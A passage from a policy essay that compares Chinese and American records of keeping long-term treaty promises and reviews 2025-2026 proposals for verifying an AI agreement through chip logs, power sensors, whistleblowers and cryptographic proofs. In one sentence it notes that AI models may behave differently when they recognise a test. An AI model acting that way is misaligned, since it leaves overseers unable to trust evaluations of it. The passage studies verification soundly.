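China's promise about Hong Kong was the longest it has made to a Western government, and it is a good test of whether rule by a single party keeps policy consistent. Britain governed most of the territory under a lease that ended in 1997. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, a treaty that both governments ratified and registered with the United Nations, Britain agreed to return all of it. China declared that Hong Kong would have "a high degree of autonomy" except in foreign affairs and defence, with its own laws and courts and the freedoms of speech, press and assembly, and that these policies would remain unchanged for 50 years, until 2047.

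For the first two decades after the handover, under Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and then Xi, Hong Kong kept most of this. Its courts remained independent, and newspapers attacked the government freely. In 2016 Britain alleged a serious breach for the first time, after a Hong Kong bookseller who sold gossipy books about Chinese leaders vanished and turned up in mainland custody. In 2019 huge protests against a bill to allow extradition to the mainland turned violent. On 30 June 2020 China's national legislature imposed a security law on Hong Kong without a vote in the city's legislature. The law created broadly worded crimes such as subversion and collusion with foreign forces, let Hong Kong's leader choose which judges would hear cases under it, and allowed mainland courts to try some of those cases.

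Britain's foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, called the law a "clear and serious" breach of the Joint Declaration. In March 2021, after Beijing cut the share of directly elected seats in the legislature and began vetting candidates, Britain declared China in ongoing non-compliance. The Joint Declaration provides no court or arbitrator, so Britain could do little to enforce it. Its main response was to let several million Hong Kong residents with a form of British nationality move to Britain.

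China answers that the 1984 Joint Declaration was about returning Hong Kong, and that Britain has had no right to supervise the territory since handing it over. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman, Lu Kang, called the declaration a "historical document" with no practical significance. Chinese officials also describe the policies that were to last 50 years as a statement of China's own policy, not a promise to Britain. They say that national security is always a matter for the central government, and that the 2020 national security law ended a year of violence and affected only a small number of offenders.

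The treaty's text supports Britain, although the protests did threaten public order and any central government would have wanted to respond. China states the policies in its own name, but in a later paragraph both governments "agree to implement" them, and the treaty gives Hong Kong its own power to make laws. The best point in Beijing's favour is that the treaty leaves defence to the central government and contains little about internal security, which Hong Kong was supposed to handle itself.

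China stayed in the treaty but changed its reading of what it had promised, much as it did with Xi's sentence about the Spratly Islands. Its policy changed even though the same party had ruled throughout. The change fits Press's account better. In 1997 Hong Kong's economy was about 18% as large as the mainland's, and by 2020 it was under 3%, so Beijing had much less to lose by alarming the city's businesses. Meanwhile, the protests had raised what the party thought was at stake.

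Downs and Jones would limit the lesson of Hong Kong to promises that become burdensome for the same reason, a challenge to the party's control. A cap on the size of AI training runs would not obviously challenge that control, but foreign inspectors inside data centres that also hold police records might.

### Promises that outlived presidents

The closest American counterpart is the Panama Canal. The United States built the canal and controlled a strip of land on either side of it. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter signed treaties to hand it over by the end of 1999, and the Senate consented in 1978 by 68 votes to 32, one more than necessary. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against giving up the canal, but he carried out the treaties as president. His successor, George H. W. Bush, invaded Panama in 1989 to remove its ruler, and the handover still went ahead on time. In January 2025, Trump announced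 that the United States would take the canal back.

The United States has stayed in NATO, the Western military alliance, since 1949, under 14 presidents. But the members have invoked its promise of mutual defence only once, after the attacks on the United States in September 2001, so Washington has never had to fight a major power to keep it. President Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan on 1 January 1980, after a year's notice, because China had made this withdrawal a condition of diplomatic relations.

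China's complaint that American policy lacks continuity concerns arms sales to Taiwan. In a joint statement of August 1982, the United States said that its arms sales would not exceed the level of recent years and that it "intends gradually to reduce" them. In 1992 President Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters, which is very hard to reconcile with that text. American officials reply that the promise depended on China's pursuing a peaceful settlement with Taiwan, a condition Reagan put in a secret memorandum but not in the statement. The 1982 wording on reductions stated only an intention, as did Xi's later remark that China did "not intend" to militarise the Spratlys, and each government has used that loophole.

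Long-term American commitments have tended to last when many Republicans and Democrats had a stake in them or when they were hard to reverse. Neither condition is a trait of the United States itself, so a foreign government would do better to check whether the proposed agreement meets either one than to count the promises Washington has kept.

### What inspectors could see

Scher and colleagues want inspections to make up for the lack of trust. Much of the technical work on whether inspections could do that appeared in 2025.

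Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. An inspector would have to confirm that a developer's reports about its declared computing are true, and that it has no undeclared data centres or scattered stocks of chips. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence:

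- security features inside the chips that log what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- protected whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of intelligence agencies

A developer that falsified its logs would also have to fake its electricity use and keep all its engineers quiet. Governments could start the whistleblower programmes and interviews soon, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. The technical methods could eventually be more precise, but in 2025 many did not exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expected cheats to get around them until research made substantial progress.

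Some inspected governments would refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach, and that nuclear inspectors already have grounds to treat refusal as a sign of a more serious violation.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, is more optimistic about timing, concluding that governments could check rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, but others would need major investment. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, adds that having developers report on their own systems, as the United States, Europe and China do, does not replace outside oversight.

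In the newest study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) explain how to turn a broad goal into specific claims that an outsider could check. They discuss checks based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which broadly means relying on inspectors, mathematical evidence and computing equipment. The methods differ in maturity, and the researchers say that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing. So by late 2026 a government could not yet rely on such checks to make up for a bad record. The collaboration between Chinese and American authors is mildly encouraging, though they don't speak for either government.

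### Proof before trust

Some Chinese scholars want checks for the same reason as Scher and colleagues. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University thinks it is a mistake to put off cooperation until trust is rebuilt. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), she points out that American and Soviet negotiators agreed to inspections without first trusting each other. She describes records that a developer could not alter unnoticed, and cryptographic methods that could prove to an outsider which model ran, without revealing the model or its data. She writes that Beijing cannot separate safety tests designed around American companies' models from those companies' interests, and that Washington gets little reassurance from a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider has checked.

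Dong also acknowledges that governments would still argue about where to draw the line and whose test data to use. Models change quickly and, unlike missiles, may behave differently when they recognise a test. She therefore wants checks to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. A rule on the amount of computing would avoid the problem of models recognising tests, because inspectors would measure chips instead of the model's behaviour.

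In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) draws on her experience in the international fight against money laundering, including as chair of Israel's national authority. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and argues that cheating need only be likely enough to be discovered, and the consequences serious enough, to make compliance the sensible choice. On this view, a bad record matters mainly as a reason to make the consequences more serious.

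Checks can't completely remove the need for trust, because governments have to agree to them first. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the main obstacles to cooperation are political and that official talks need at least some mutual confidence. In September she advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The chip rule that the United States announced just before the Shenzhen meeting was the kind of restriction she advised against.

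Trust also matters more for some promises than for others. The channel for AI incidents depends on honesty, because neither government could easily discover an incident that the other chose to hide. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the channel when it was still a proposal. A record of honest reporting would be valuable evidence for this promise. China's unexplained silence about its past biological research and the American failure to file a greenhouse gas inventory are both reasonable causes for worry.

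### What checking cannot prevent

Reliable inspections would make disagreement about China's character matter much less. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one American official thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing would attempt a secret training run, and another thinks the chance is 10%. Without inspections, they are 40 percentage points apart and will probably never agree on a treaty. If inspectors would catch 95 of every 100 attempts, the chance of an undetected run is 2.5% by the first official's estimate and 0.5% by the second's. Nobody has shown that inspectors could do that well, and if they caught only half of all attempts, the officials would still be 20 points apart.

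Inspections do much less to prevent withdrawal. Helfer (2005) found in *Exiting Treaties* that clauses allowing states to leave are widespread, and a government that uses one leaves openly, so inspectors have no violation to detect. If the United States had a 20% chance of leaving an AI agreement in each presidential term, the agreement would have about a 33% chance of surviving five terms. If the chance of leaving were 5% per term, the agreement would have about a 77% chance of surviving. Better monitoring devices would not lower the chance of leaving from 20% to 5%.

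Verification could still make withdrawal a little less likely. A president who could see that China was complying would have one less reason to leave and would find it harder to justify leaving to allies. But neither consideration kept the United States in the Iran deal. To assess the risk of withdrawal, Beijing would still have to study American politics, and Washington would still have to judge how Xi or his successor might see China's interests in ten years.
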